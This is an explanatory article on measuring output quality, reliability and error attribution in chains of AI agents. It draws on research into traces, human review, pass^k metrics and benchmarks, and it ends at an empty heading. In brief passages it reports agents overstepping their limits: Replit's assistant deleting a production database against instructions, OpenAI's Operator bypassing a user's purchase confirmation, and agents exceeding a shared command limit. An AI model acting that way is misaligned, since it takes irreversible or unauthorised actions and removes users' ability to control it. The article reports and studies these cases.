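# Measuring output quality and tracing errors in chains of AI agents

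## Agents, chains and the meaning of output quality

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop. It chooses an action, such as a web search or a computer command, reads the result, and chooses again until it stops. Developers also join agents into chains, where one agent's output becomes the next one's input. Measuring output quality means finding out how often such a system produces work that is good enough for its purpose. Tracing errors means working back from a bad result to find which agent went wrong and when. Both draw on software testing and reliability engineering, the study of how machines fail. Most of the research specific to AI agents dates from 2025 and 2026.

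The word "agent" has no settled meaning. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) quotes two AI companies. OpenAI describes systems that "independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic's definition depends on whether the model directs its own process and tool use. This ambiguity causes practical problems, because a system that only calls a tool and one that pursues a goal over many steps can both be called agents but need quite different tests.

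### Three kinds of system

For measurement, what happens to a model's output matters more than the label. An assistant's output goes to a person, who reads it and decides whether to use it. Someone who asks for a draft email, fixes two sentences and presses send is using an assistant, however capable the model is. When an agent works alone, its output takes effect directly, for example by changing a file or sending a payment, and any checking comes afterwards. A pipeline joins several agents so that the output of one becomes input to another, and a person may see only the last output, or none.

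Real products often fall between these kinds. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) sorts agents into five levels by the role the user keeps. At the second level, the user is a collaborator who can edit the agent's work or take it over at any point. At the third, the user is a consultant, and the agent plans and carries out most of the task, asking for expertise or preferences along the way. A product can also switch from one kind to another within a session, for example if it runs searches unasked but stops for approval before a purchase.

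Human review does not guarantee quality. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) mentions a report that Deloitte Australia prepared for the government, which contained references to nonexistent works and an invented court quotation, apparently generated by AI. Without review, an error can cause damage directly. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports, among other incidents, that Replit's coding assistant deleted a production database despite instructions not to, and that OpenAI's Operator, a web-browsing agent, bypassed the user's confirmation to make a purchase. In a pipeline, a bad output can also become another agent's input.

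### Four agents and a wrong figure

A hypothetical pipeline of four agents produces reports on a company's revenue growth. Its developer has tested each agent separately, on correct inputs.

| Agent | Job | Success rate alone, on correct inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Planner | Divides the request into tasks | 98% |
| Searcher | Finds the revenue figures | 90% |
| Analyst | Calculates the growth rate | 95% |
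| Writer | Turns the result into a report | 97% |

In one faulty run, the searcher fetches the figure for the wrong year, the analyst uses it without checking the date, and the writer publishes the resulting growth rate.

*Trace-Level Analysis of Information Contamination in Multi-Agent Systems* (Mazhar, Suri and Galhotra, 2026) describes a similar case, in which a workflow has to name the division with the highest revenue growth. A program that reads tables misinterprets some merged header cells, so later steps use the wrong columns and produce impossibly large growth rates. Those rates trigger retries and cross-checks, and the run grows from three steps to nine. A figure from the wrong year may not trigger any checks, because it is a genuine revenue figure for the right company. Mazhar and colleagues call such data "locally valid but globally corrupting".

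### Steps, traces and graders

A step is one action or message by one agent. The trace is the ordered record of all the steps in one run; some researchers call it a trajectory or a transcript. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, write it as

$$\tau = (s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, \ldots, s_T),$$

where $s_t$ is the state of the system at time $t$ and $a_t$ is the action that follows. Exactly one agent acts at a time, and a function $\phi(t)$ gives that agent. A mistake is then a pair $(i, t)$, meaning that agent $i$ took a wrong action at step $t$. In the revenue run, the bad search is such a pair, with the searcher as $i$. The result of the whole run is $Z(\tau)$, which equals 1 if the system fails and 0 if it succeeds.

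The grader supplies the value of $Z$ by deciding whether an output is good enough. It can be a test, a person or a model acting as judge. Anthropic's engineering guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* compares the three. Tests in code are fast, cheap and repeatable, but they can reject a valid answer in a form that nobody anticipated. Models can grade free-form text, but their grades are somewhat random and need to be calibrated against those of human graders. Human experts give the best judgements but are slow and expensive. A run has end-to-end success when the system's final output meets the task's standard, whatever happened in the earlier steps.

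An agent's "final output" can mean its closing message or the state it leaves behind. In Anthropic's example, a flight-booking agent can end its run by saying that the flight is booked, but success depends on whether the database contains a reservation. An agent can also bring the database into the correct state but fail to return the result that the task required. *APIFlow-Bench* (2026), a test built from long sequences of calls to online services, accounts for this possibility in its scoring. The standard for success can also be too narrow. Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model from 2025, failed one booking task as written because it had found a loophole in the airline's policy, although its solution was better for the customer than the expected one.

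A success rate also depends on the model's harness, the software that assembles what the model reads and carries out the actions it chooses. *When Agents Fail* (2026) therefore treats an end-to-end score as the joint result of the model and the harness. In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) compared seven models, now superseded, in three harnesses on the same 89 command-line tasks. GPT-5 passed 34% of them in one harness and 45% in another.

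### Errors, contaminated states and failures

An error is a wrong step, and a failure is a final output that misses the task's standard. A run that contains an uncorrected error but has not yet failed is in a contaminated state, which can last a long time. The revenue run enters this state when the searcher returns the wrong year's figure, stays in it while the analyst calculates and the writer drafts the report, and fails when the finished report is wrong.

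Zhao and colleagues use "error" and "failure" in these senses. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the older vocabulary of dependable computing, where "fault" means the candidate cause and "error" means the deviation in the system's state.

One run that Zhao and colleagues examined shows how long contamination can stay hidden. GPT-5 had to build a website inside an existing code repository. At step 2, its command to enter the repository's folder failed without any message, and the agent assumed it had worked. It then wrote every page of the site in the wrong folder. The first visible sign of trouble came at step 23, when the version-control program reported no repository there. Across 1,184 failed runs, the error that determined the outcome came at a median of step 7, and the first visible sign at about step 16.

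Wang and colleagues studied 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems and counted 74 in which later steps kept and reused the wrong state. They used a language model for the annotation and report no measure of agreement between human annotators, so the count is best taken as approximate.

Contamination can lie outside the agents. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026) starts from 319 runs, each two-thirds of the way through its task, after an agent has written a wrong value to persistent storage and received confirmation that the write succeeded. Deleting the bad step from the agent's history at that point would leave the wrong value in storage and remove the agent's record of how the value got there.

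Many errors never lead to failure. Zhao and colleagues found that 71% of the successful runs had recovered from at least one error. If the analyst had checked the date and sent the searcher back, the revenue run would have succeeded with an error in its trace, and its pass/fail score would have been the same as that of a run without errors.

Mazhar and colleagues tested the same point experimentally. They corrupted the information that agents extracted from files, then compared each corrupted run with a clean run of the same task, using 614 paired runs. In 40.3% of them, the agents took a different route after the corruption but still reached the correct answer. In 15.3%, they followed much the same route but got the answer wrong. How orderly a trace looks is therefore weak evidence of whether the run succeeded.

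A run can also fail when every agent follows its instructions. Suppose the searcher was told to find "annual revenue", with no year specified, the analyst was told to calculate growth from the figures supplied, and the writer was told to report the analyst's result. All three did so. But the report as a whole also needed figures from the right years, and no agent's instructions included that requirement.

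Heng (2026), in *Global Coherence*, tested a team with a requirement of this kind. A planner, an executor and a verifier shared a limit of 20 commands. Each agent had good reasons for the commands it ran, but the team used about three times its allowance and broke the limit in all five runs. When the agents could see a live count, they still broke it in four runs out of five. The violations stopped only when the harness kept the count and refused the twenty-first command, which made exceeding the limit impossible. Five runs per arrangement is a small sample, but the second result suggests that showing agents the count does not reliably keep them within the limit.

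Sometimes no agent writes the final output. Wang and colleagues searched the logs of 58 failed runs of Magentic-One, a system in which one agent directs several specialists. In 26 of them, the model provider's content filter had stopped the directing agent, and in 25 of those, the harness then printed a final answer that no agent had produced.

### The parts and the whole

The percentages in the table describe individual components, each tested with correct input. *ADRA-Bank* (2025), a benchmark for agents that do academic research, separates this kind of test from end-to-end testing. In its isolated mode, each stage receives the correct output of the stages before it, while in its end-to-end mode, it receives what those stages actually produced. The table's figures come from isolated tests, so the writer's 97% is its success rate when the analysis is right. It doesn't measure how the writer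 handles a wrong analysis, which is what the writer received in the failed run, after the analyst had worked from a wrong figure.

The gap between the two conditions can be large. *ChainSWE* (2026) has coding agents repair several bugs one after another in the same code. Of 663 failures on the second or third bug, 318 (48%) were on bugs that the same model fixed when it started from correctly repaired code instead of its own earlier work.

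Agents can also fail at a stage for reasons other than bad input. In *A case study of evaluating AI agents on a neuroscience data-to-discovery pipeline*, Horstmann, Lin and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents the seven stages of an analysis of fly behaviour, first one at a time and then all together. Agents largely passed two of the stages alone, aligning the flies' trajectories and locating points on their bodies, but passed them less often within the full task. The graders scored both stages independently of earlier outputs, so inherited errors can't explain the drop. Horstmann and colleagues suggest that the agents struggled with long instructions and sustained work. A single agent carried out every stage, so the result applies only loosely to a team of specialist agents. It is still a reason not to infer the quality of a chain from the quality of its separate stages, for instance by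 multiplying the four rates in the table.

It is also unsafe to infer how well each component works from the end-to-end result. *Position* (2026), a critique of coding benchmarks, borrows software engineering's distinction between unit tests, which check one component, and integration tests, which check components working together. An integration test is closer to real use, but when it fails it does not show which component broke. An end-to-end score can even lead evaluators to the wrong cause. In one of the security tasks in *Beyond End-to-End Success* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash seemed to be bad at reusing information it had obtained earlier, but checkpoints along the run showed that it usually didn't get far enough to obtain that information.

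Longer chains make the problem worse. *Asking Questions the Right Way* (2026) describes eight agents that work in sequence to help people formulate prompts. The system's logs contain evidence about the work of three agents, and by the paper's own account, no outcome for the user can be traced to a particular agent.

Measuring quality and attributing failure are therefore separate tasks. Measuring quality covers many runs and doesn't require knowing what went wrong in any of them. Attributing failure means identifying the agent and step that caused a single run to fail. This can be slow; for example, three experts spent a total of about 84 hours labelling 184 failed runs for Zhang and colleagues.

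The revenue pipeline raises two questions: how good the system is, and which agent was responsible for the error. On the first, the developer has four percentages, all from tests on correct inputs, but no measure of the quality of the reports that the four agents produce together. On the second, the searcher fetched the wrong figure, the analyst did not check the date, and the writer published the result. Researchers use competing definitions of what makes an agent responsible.

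## Measuring quality when a person reviews the output

For an assistant, the simplest of the three kinds of system, tests should measure the person and the AI together. Testing the model alone leaves out the effect of the person's review. A bad draft does no harm if the reader repairs it, but a tired reader can approve a mistake they would normally catch.

Evaluators can measure the AI system and its reviewer together at five points, ordered here from farthest from the user's goal to nearest: whether the person accepts the draft, how much they change it, how long the review takes, whether someone later reverses or redoes the work, and whether the work achieves its purpose. Software logs can record acceptance with almost no extra effort, but data on whether the work achieves its purpose can take years to collect.

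### Acceptance, editing and review time

The acceptance rate is the share of drafts that people use, and it depends heavily on what counts as use. Much of the data comes from hospitals where a language model drafts replies to patients' messages. In *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, 100 clinicians sent 919 replies and started from the draft in 58% of them. Of those, only 43%, or about a quarter of all replies sent, kept more than a tenth of the suggested text. The rate's most serious flaw is that it counts a draft with an error as a success if the reviewer approves it. It also leaves out the cost of drafts that nobody uses. At the New York health system in *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025), staff used 19.4% of drafts, and the software wrote one for every message, including the 80% that received no reply.

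The amount of editing is more informative. Researchers often report it as edit distance, the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn the draft into the final text. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, physicians changed a median of 9.0% of the words in 960 AI-written notes and left 14.9% of the notes untouched. But individual physicians' averages ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%, so the figure depends on the editor as well as the draft. Most edits seem to concern substance. In the 200 patient visits covered by *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation*, changes to orders, symptoms and prescriptions were far more common than changes of style. But edit distance doesn't give important edits extra weight, so correcting a dose from 5 to 50 milligrams, which adds one character, can count for less than making a greeting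 friendlier, which can change a dozen words. It also leaves out errors that the editor didn't notice.

Review time shows whether the assistant saves any work. TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* reports a saving of about 20 seconds per reply, but reviewing and editing the drafts might cancel it. Researchers at Dartmouth analysed 146,000 conversations between patients and their doctors and concluded that editing a draft may take longer than writing the reply from scratch (*AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients*, Dartmouth, 2026).

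A short review can also mean that the person barely looked. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, imagines two analysts with the same AI-drafted brief, which would take 90 minutes to write by hand. One checks it against company filings, fixes two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other likes the draft and finishes in six. To compare such cases, Lijo reports time and errors side by side. Let $\tau$ be the share of working time that the assistant saves, $\bar T_B$ the average time per task without it, and $\delta$ the increase in the share of finished work that contains a defect. When the assistant is faster but lets more defects through, it pays only if a defect costs less to deal with later than

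$$\lambda^* = \frac{\tau \bar T_B}{\delta}.$$

If it saves 18 minutes per task and adds three defects per hundred tasks, the break-even cost is 18/0.03, or 600 minutes per defect.

### The error rate after review

Three quantities determine how many errors get past a reviewer: the share of drafts that are wrong ($q$), the share of wrong drafts that the reviewer catches ($d$), and the share of good drafts that the reviewer wrongly rejects ($r$). Suppose that 10% of drafts are wrong, and that the reviewer catches 70% of those and rejects 5% of the good ones. For 1,000 drafts, this gives:

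| | Approved | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong drafts | 30 | 70 | 100 |
| Good drafts | 855 | 45 | 900 |
| All drafts | 885 | 115 | 1,000 |

So 3% of all drafts are both wrong and approved. Among approved drafts, the share is 30/885, or 3.4%. In general,

$$P(\text{wrong and approved}) = q(1-d), \qquad P(\text{wrong} \mid \text{approved}) = \frac{q(1-d)}{q(1-d) + (1-q)(1-r)}.$$

If the reviewer throws rejected drafts away, 3.4% of the work recipients get is wrong. If the reviewer replaces every rejected draft with a correct one, recipients get 1,000 pieces of work, and 3% of them are wrong.

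If the number of drafts doubles while the reviewer's hours stay the same, each draft gets half the time. How far detection falls depends on how errors turn up during a search. Lijo uses a standard formula from search theory, in which the chance of finding a defect within $V$ minutes is $1 - e^{-V/\kappa}$, where $\kappa$ is the average time needed to find one. A detection rate of 70% means $e^{-V/\kappa} = 0.3$. Halving $V$ turns 0.3 into its square root, 0.55, so detection drops to 45%.

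Of 2,000 drafts, 200 are wrong, and the reviewer now approves about 110 of those along with 1,710 good ones. The error rate among approved drafts rises from 3.4% to 6.0%, and the number of approved errors from 30 to 110, although the model is as accurate as before. A model that makes half as many mistakes would bring the rate down to 2.9%, but the reviewer would still approve 55 errors, compared with 30 before the volume doubled.

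### How many errors reviewers catch

The 70% in this example is an assumption, and measured detection rates vary widely. PCMed Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes a 2025 study in which Biro and colleagues gave 20 primary care physicians 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, four of which contained errors. According to the medical reference service epocrates, the physicians sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts without any edits, and 13 to 15 of the 20 failed to deal with the errors adequately, which implies a detection rate of roughly 25% to 35%. Medical Economics reported that all but one physician sent at least one reply containing an error. With $d$ at 30% and the other values unchanged, 7.6% of approved drafts would be wrong, not much better than the 10% before review.

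Reviewers did better in other studies. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, one of 50 AI drafts described procedures that nobody had performed. Five of the six physicians who worked from it removed the false passage, but the sixth, who was the least experienced, left it in. *For the record*, a review of automated note-taking in healthcare, cites a fall in clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8% when people checked notes made by speech recognition. It adds that omissions may be particularly hard to spot because the reader has to notice that something is missing.

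Whether an error is visible may matter more than how hard people try. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code either was correct, failed a visible check, or contained a silent defect that the available checks did not reveal. Participants readily identified the visible failures but often missed the silent defects, while feeling highly confident. Many had run generic checks that could not have exposed the problem. The wrong year in the revenue report is also a silent defect, because a reviewer has to check the report against the company's accounts to notice it.

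Showing reviewers more of the agent's work does not necessarily help. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) watched 12 employees of a large technology firm use a web-browsing agent that displayed each action it took. The person and the agent together gave a wrong answer in 10 of 12 attempts to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes, compared with 5 of 10 attempts to collect recipes and 1 of 9 to order a pizza. The researchers then designed a display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. In a further study with 12 participants, people found errors faster with this display, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right. The samples are small, but the result agrees with the physicians' study, in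 which 75% of participants considered the AI drafts safe. The share of errors that reviewers catch has to be measured directly, because their confidence is a poor guide to it.

To measure how often reviewers catch errors, an evaluator needs to know which drafts are wrong. The evaluator can plant known errors in drafts or have independent experts audit a sample of approved work. Ordinary usage logs are not enough, because they record only the errors that reviewers caught.

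### Reversal and rework

Some missed errors show up later, when somebody has to undo the work. Software teams have good records of this. A developer proposes a code change as a pull request, a colleague reviews it and merges it into the product, and a later pull request, called a revert, can undo it.

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at one software company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer with AI. The researchers compared each developer's output before and after the developer started using AI tools, and used colleagues whose AI use had not changed to control for company-wide trends.

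Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3, a factor of 2.09. He et al. link about a 1.5-fold increase to developers' own use of AI. The rest of the increase occurred among all developers at once in early 2026, so the researchers could not tell how much of it AI had caused. Meanwhile, the share of pull requests that were reverts declined slightly.

Over the same period, the share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written comment from a person fell from 39% to 21%. Total pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the pool of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so the number of pull requests per reviewer doubled. By the end, automated reviewers, which make errors of their own, covered about 84% of pull requests.

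Does the flat revert rate mean that quality held up? A revert requires two things: the change has to be wrong, and someone has to discover this and choose to undo it. Roughly,

$$\text{reversal rate} = P(\text{wrong} \mid \text{approved}) \times P(\text{found and undone} \mid \text{wrong and approved}).$$

Suppose, using the error rates from the worked example, that 3.4% of approved changes are wrong and developers find and undo half of them. The reversal rate is 1.7%. If the error rate then rises to 6.0% but developers find and undo only 28% of the errors, the reversal rate is still 1.7%. It is plausible that developers would find that much smaller a share of the errors when they read less of the code.

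He and colleagues also caution that rapid growth in volume dilutes the share of reverts, and that reverts miss many defects, incidents and maintenance problems. Developers can also repair a bad change without undoing it. The researchers estimate that bug-fix pull requests per developer grew 2.6 times, against 1.8 times for all pull requests, but could not tell whether the fixes addressed old defects or new AI-written ones. In one check, however, the author of an AI-written change was no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the same code repository over the next two weeks. The evidence counts against a sudden collapse in quality but doesn't rule out a slow decline.

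The company had unlimited AI budgets and a public target, so its review habits may not be typical. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers public code from 224 organisations that work on AI. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests without signs of AI use, and the rate was typically 8.1 percentage points lower for pull requests with such signs. That gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by contributor, which suggests that a few very active accounts produced it. The review rate was below 30% among the most heavily automated accounts.

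### Final outcomes

A merged pull request is only a step towards software that people use. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) tracks the effect of AI through to releases, using data on more than 100,000 GitHub developers. It matches each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same calendar week a year earlier. Three generations of tools together raised commits, or saved sets of code changes, by 180%, but raised releases, the packaged versions of a program, by only 30%. This comparison slightly exaggerates the gap, because the release figure leaves out agents that work unattended. Without those agents, the increase in commits is about 140%.

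Coding agents that work alongside a developer increased lines of code by 741%, pull requests by 65% and releases by 20%. A company that doubles its pull requests has therefore not necessarily doubled what it ships.

Demirer and colleagues explain the difference by bottlenecks. Before a release, people still have to review the code, combine it with other changes and decide that the product is ready, and extra code is a poor substitute for that effort. They put the elasticity of substitution between AI output and human effort at 0.25, where zero would mean that neither can replace the other at all. As an illustration, give the two inputs equal weight in the standard formula for such a production stage:

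$$Y = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}X^{-3} + \tfrac{1}{2}H^{-3}\right)^{-1/3},$$

where $X$ is the code coming in, $H$ is human effort, and both start at 1. Doubling $X$ alone raises the stage's output $Y$ by 21%, and no amount of additional code can raise it by more than 26%. Several such stages in a row shrink the gain further.

Differences in what the measures count may also contribute. AI tools tend to write longer code, which inflates the early measures, and a release may contain more improvements than it used to, which a count of releases would miss. But usage data don't suggest a large hidden benefit. In four app marketplaces, the number of new apps generally rose, but their total usage in the first three months after launch did not.

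A Swedish trial of breast cancer screening assigned AI at random, which neither of these software studies did. It judged the result by what later happened to the patients. The trial, reported in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026), divided 105,934 women into two groups. In one, two radiologists read each mammogram, as is usual in Sweden. In the other, AI sorted the mammograms into those for one radiologist and those for two, and helped the radiologists detect cancers.

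The main measure was the rate of interval cancers, which are those that screening missed and doctors diagnosed before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. It therefore includes mistakes that no one noticed at the time. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The researchers had decided in advance to accept the AI-supported method if it was at most 20% worse. The result meets that standard but doesn't show that the method is better on this measure. Screening found 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without it. Specificity was 98.5% in both groups, so false alarms were equally rare. The trial compared two complete ways of working, so it didn't need to separate the radiologist's contribution from the software's, but it required more than 100,000 participants and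 several years.

### When review makes an unreliable assistant usable

Rabanser and colleagues describe the human reviewer as a "reliability backstop", and argue that human review is how coding assistants became popular despite their mistakes. On this view, an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest can be a useful assistant, even if it should not work unattended. *A large language model for complex cardiology care* supports the argument. Cardiologists judged that 6.5% of the model's responses contained clinically significant fabrications, but the cardiologists usually identified these, and their assessments contained fewer errors with the model's help than without it.

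The argument depends on review taking less time than doing the work. OpenAI said that leading models could complete the tasks in GDPval, its test based on professional work, about 100 times faster than experts. Lijo points out that when an expert has to review each output and redo the failures, the speed-up for GPT-5, a model from 2025, is between 1.12 and 1.39 times.

It also depends on how much reviewers trust the assistant. In Lijo's model, a missed defect costs $c$ minutes later on and a caught one costs $R$ minutes to repair. After $V$ minutes of checking, one more minute finds a defect with probability of about $qe^{-V/\kappa}/\kappa$ and saves $c - R$ minutes if it does. A sensible reviewer stops when the expected saving falls to one minute, which happens when

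$$qe^{-V/\kappa} = \frac{\kappa}{c-R}.$$

The left side is the share of drafts that are wrong and approved. The right side does not contain $q$, so a better model leads to less checking but the same share of approved errors, until its error rate is so low that checking takes more time than it saves. If a defect takes five minutes to find, ten to repair and 600 to deal with after release, that happens below an error rate of 0.85%. A reviewer who thinks the model is ten times more accurate than it is saves about 12 minutes per task but causes a net loss of 33.5 minutes. Lijo tested the effect of too much trust only on an AI reviewer. It let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs when told that errors were ten times rarer than they were, and in none when told the true rate.

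Review can make good output worse. Suppose that a model is wrong 2% of the time. The reviewer catches 30% of its errors, rejects 5% of its good drafts, and makes a mistake in 20% of the replacements. The errors the reviewer approves come to 1.4% of all the work and the new mistakes to 1.1%, so the error rate rises from 2% to 2.5%. Experiments suggest that this happens in practice. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism* summarises an analysis of 106 studies by Vaccaro and colleagues, in which people with AI outperformed people alone by an average of 0.64 standard deviations, but did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two working alone.

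Reviewing only some of the output can limit both the cost and the damage. The share of output that people must review then becomes a measure of the assistant. Wang and colleagues cite a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, one needed people to review 39.2% of its output and the other 29.6%.

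## Measuring an agent that works alone

When an agent works alone, nobody reviews its output before it takes effect, so every failure matters. Evaluators usually report the mean success rate, which is the share of a set of tasks that the agent completes. But two agents with the same rate can behave very differently.

### One success rate, two agents

Suppose the developer of the revenue pipeline has two versions of the searcher, and both find the right figure 90% of the time overall. Version A succeeds 90% of the time for every company. Version B succeeds every time for half of the companies and 80% of the time for the others.

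Two other measures help to tell such agents apart. The first, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of $k$ separate runs of the same task succeeds. The second, pass^k, is the chance that all $k$ succeed. If the agent succeeds at task $t$ with probability $p_t$, and there are $T$ tasks, then

$$\text{pass@}k = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[1-(1-p_t)^k\right], \qquad \text{pass\textasciicircum}k = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} p_t^k.$$

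For eight runs, version A has a pass^8 of $0.9^8$, or 43%. Version B has $(1 + 0.8^8)/2$, or 58%. Both have a pass@8 of almost exactly 100%, so that measure doesn't separate them.

A high pass@k is useful when something, such as a test that runs the code, can pick out a correct attempt. Pass^k is the better measure for an agent that answers the same refund request from eight customers, because every customer needs the right answer.

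The mean success rate alone doesn't determine pass^k. An agent with a 90% mean has a pass^8 of 43% (0.9^8) if all tasks are equally hard for it, which is the lowest value possible with that mean. If it always succeeds at nine tasks in ten and always fails at the tenth, its pass^8 is 90%.

In practice, evaluators don't know $p_t$. They run each task $n$ times, count the successes $c$, and estimate

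$$\widehat{\text{pass@}k} = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}, \qquad \widehat{\text{pass\textasciicircum}k} = \frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}},$$

then average over the tasks. The fractions count groups of $k$ runs. Five runs, for example, form ten pairs. If three runs succeed, three of the pairs contain two successes and one contains two failures, so pass^2 is 30% and pass@2 is 90%. Putting the observed rate of 60% straight into the first pair of formulas would give 36% and 84%. On average, that shortcut overstates pass^k and understates pass@k. The estimators also need at least $k$ runs per task, so five runs can't give a pass^8.

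### Four dimensions of reliability

Repeated success is only one part of reliability. Rabanser and colleagues divide reliability into consistency, robustness, predictability and safety, based on how engineers certify aircraft, nuclear plants and cars. They measure these four dimensions with twelve metrics, each scored from 0 to 1, with higher being better.

| Dimension | Metric | What it measures |
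|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Whether repeated runs of a task end the same way |
| | Action types | Whether the runs use the same mix of actions |
| | Action order | Whether the actions come in the same sequence |
| | Resources | How much cost, time and the number of calls vary |
| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy when tools fail, relative to normal accuracy |
| | Environment | Accuracy after harmless changes, such as a new date format |
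| | Prompt | Accuracy when the instructions are reworded |
| Predictability | Calibration | Whether stated confidence matches the success rate |
| | Discrimination | Whether confidence is higher on successes than on failures |
| | Brier score | How far confidence is from the outcome, task by task |
| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks in which the agent breaks no rule |
| | Harm severity | How mild the violations are when they occur |

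Outcome consistency uses the observed success rate $\hat p_t$ for each task:

$$C_{\text{out}} = 1 - \frac{4}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\hat p_t\,(1-\hat p_t).$$

A task that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. An airline agent that approves the same refund request in three out of five attempts scores 0.04. With many runs, version A of the searcher would score 0.64 and version B 0.68. Small samples raise the score, so an agent that succeeds half the time by chance scores 0.2 on average when it is run only five times.

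Fault robustness relies on fault injection, which means inserting a known error into a run to see what follows. If $\text{Acc}_0$ is the normal success rate and $\text{Acc}_{\text{fault}}$ the rate with injected faults, then

$$R_{\text{fault}} = \min\left(\frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{fault}}}{\text{Acc}_0},\, 1\right).$$

A fall from 80% to 72% and a fall from 40% to 36% both give a ratio of 0.9, so a weak agent doesn't look fragile just because it is weak. Environment and prompt robustness are calculated the same way.

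For predictability, the agent states after each task how confident it is that it succeeded. With confidence $c_i$ between 0 and 1 and outcome $y_i$ equal to 1 for success and 0 for failure, the Brier metric is

$$P_{\text{Brier}} = 1 - \frac{(c_1-y_1)^2 + \cdots + (c_T-y_T)^2}{T}.$$

An agent that succeeds 55% of the time scores 0.63 if it always reports 90% confidence. Always reporting 55% would raise the score to 0.75, since the agent would then be calibrated, but a user still couldn't tell which results to check. If it reported 95% on its successes and 30% on its failures, it would score 0.96, and the user would know to check the low-confidence results.

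The safety score combines how often an agent breaks a rule with how much harm this does. A language model reads each trace and looks for violations, such as changing a booking without verifying the customer's identity. It rates each violation as low, medium or high, with weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 1, and the worst violation in a task counts. If $S_{\text{comp}}$ is compliance and $S_{\text{harm}}$ is 1 minus the average severity among tasks with violations, the score is

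$$R_{\text{saf}} = 1 - (1 - S_{\text{comp}})(1 - S_{\text{harm}}).$$

The overall reliability score averages consistency, robustness and predictability. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out and treat it as a separate constraint that an agent has to meet, because serious violations are rare and an average would hide them. An agent that causes severe harm in 1% of tasks has a safety score of 0.99, which would lower an average of all four dimensions by only a quarter of a percentage point. The safety score itself can also hide severe harm, because an agent that commits a minor violation in 4% of tasks gets the same 0.99. A buyer should therefore look at the frequency and severity of violations separately.

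### Two years of models

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. The models were released between early 2024 and mid-2026, and the newest included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which have since been overtaken. GAIA has 165 tasks that require web browsing, file handling and multi-step reasoning. In τ-bench, the agent serves simulated airline customers and can change bookings or issue refunds. The researchers used only the 26 τ-bench tasks with verified answers, because the other 24 contained errors.

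Each model attempted every task five times. The researchers also reworded each instruction in five ways, changed the format of the tools' data, and injected faults with a probability of 20%. They set the models' temperature, which controls the randomness of the output, to zero where they could. Variation that remained at that setting came from technical causes such as rounding on the servers, so agents running at a higher temperature may be less consistent than the results suggest.

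Overall reliability improved only slightly over the 24 months, with moderate gains on τ-bench and barely any on GAIA, while accuracy rose much more. The dimensions of reliability also changed at different rates.

Outcome consistency was low for every model. Agents that could solve a task often failed to solve it again. They tended to choose the same types of action in each run but in a different order. Their use of computing resources varied widely, especially on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models have more ways to solve a problem, which increases variation. Smaller models may also score well because failing a task every time counts as perfect consistency.

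Most models handled failing tools and changed data formats well. Rewording the instructions caused more trouble, though the effect varied greatly between models. This weakness is worrying for customer service, where people phrase the same request in different ways.

On predictability, newer models, particularly Claude models, were better calibrated, meaning that their average confidence was closer to their actual success rate. Discrimination, which is how well confidence separates correct results from wrong ones, improved on τ-bench. It did not noticeably improve on the open-ended tasks in GAIA, where some of the most recent models did worse than earlier ones.

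Safety clearly improved on τ-bench, where the newest models broke fewer rules and severe violations were rare. Charging or refunding the wrong amount was the most common violation across all models.

The study covers two benchmarks, with one harness for each, and used a language model to judge safety violations. Each of the 26 tasks accounts for almost 4% of a τ-bench score. The broad differences between dimensions are more reliable than small differences between models.

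### Whether capability makes reliability redundant

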